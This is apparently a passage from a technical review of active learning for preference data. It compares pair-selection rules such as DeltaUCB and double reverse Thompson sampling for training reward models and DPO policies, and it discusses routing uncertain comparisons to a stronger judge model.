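A comparison can be informative about the reward without being good training data for a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open language models and had a large language model judge the selected ones. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on each resulting dataset, one as a reward model and one as a policy with DPO.

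They introduced two rules that look for large differences in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response according to one random draw with the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. The table shows improvements over the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

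| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest probability interval | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Judge's best against judge's worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

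With either new rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 chosen at random. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the full original dataset.

Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the 2024 study, did worse than random selection here. It tends to select pairs of strong responses. Such pairs help train a reward model used to pick the best of 100 responses, but they give DPO little contrast to learn from.

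Choosing the comparisons with the widest probability intervals improved the reward model by no more than the researchers' allowance for noise. This may be because the rule computes each interval by subtracting the endpoints of two score intervals. As shown earlier, this can make a precisely known margin look very uncertain, so the rule may use labels on comparisons whose outcome the ensemble already predicts well.

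The last row suggests that quality differences matter more than uncertainty for DPO. Always preferring the large Qwen model's response requires no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it produced the best policy. It also produced the worst reward model and did poorly with two other policy-training algorithms. The new rules worked well for training both policies and reward models, and they required the judge to score 2 responses instead of 30. To isolate the value of uncertainty, the experiment would also need a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest mean predicted scores.

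### Why later results differ from the 2022 null result

Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active learning in 2022. Later experiments changed several conditions at once:

| Experiment | Pairs | Labels | Saving against its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | New | Simulated | About tenfold |
| Asghari and colleagues | New | Simulated | Over tenfold, partly from continuous updating |
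| Melikidze and colleagues | Chosen from 30 responses | Language-model judge | About sixfold for the policy |
| Das and colleagues | Fixed | Simulated | Over eightfold in the GPT-2 test |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed | Human | 1.5-fold on Reddit, threefold on news |

Model size and the type of ensemble don't fully explain the difference. Melo and colleagues used much larger base models and a different ensemble on the same Reddit data, and selecting comparisons by information gain alone still failed. They attribute the failure to redundant batches, an explanation that fits their experiment better than the 2022 experiment. In the 2022 experiment, the program chose each comparison from only 16 random candidates, which limits both redundancy and how much any selection rule can gain.

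New responses probably account for some of the larger savings, because they provide more pairs to choose from and can follow the policy as it changes. However, Das and colleagues reported a large saving with fixed pairs, so new responses aren't needed for a large saving in an easy setting with noiseless labels.

The simulated labels in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues were about as noisy as human ones. Two simulated labels for the same pair agreed 62 percent of the time, and Melo and colleagues give 60 to 75 percent as typical for people. But the simulator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with one fixed reward function. People can have cyclic preferences or favour copied text because they are in a hurry, so an ensemble may be less able to identify which human labels would be useful.

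The only experiment in the table with human labels also has the smallest saving on familiar data. It used fixed pairs, so it cannot show whether the human labels or the fixed pairs caused the small saving. An experiment could separate the two by collecting human labels on newly written pairs and comparing random with active selection from the same candidates.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

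Uncertainty can also determine which pairs go to a better judge instead of the reward model. In the routing test described earlier, sending DeepSeek-R1 only the most uncertain pairs, a little under half of each test set, gave most of the gain from sending it every pair.

Whether routing is worthwhile depends on the cost of a call relative to the cost of an error. The published figures imply these averages:

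| Test set | Judge calls per error avoided, uncertain pairs | Judge calls per error avoided, remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 10 | 82 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 9 |

If an error costs as much as 20 calls to the judge, a developer should send the judge only the uncertain pairs from RewardBench. The developer should send it every pair from RM-Bench, because the reward model makes many errors there even where its estimated uncertainty is low. Using the same uncertainty threshold for both test sets would therefore be a poor choice.

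Routing requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for the same reason active learning does. On a true tie, no judge can predict an annotator's choice better than chance, so calling the judge doesn't help. Unlike active learning, routing corrects only the current verdict unless the developer adds the judge's answer to the training data. Adding it could reduce future calls, but the reward model would also learn any biases the judge has.

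Human judges are much more expensive. If each pair took five minutes, judging 42.5 percent of 100,000 pairs, the share routed in the RewardBench test, would take one person nearly two years of full-time work. A developer could afford to send them only a small share, but when few pairs were sent in the routing test, choosing them by uncertainty was little better than choosing at random.
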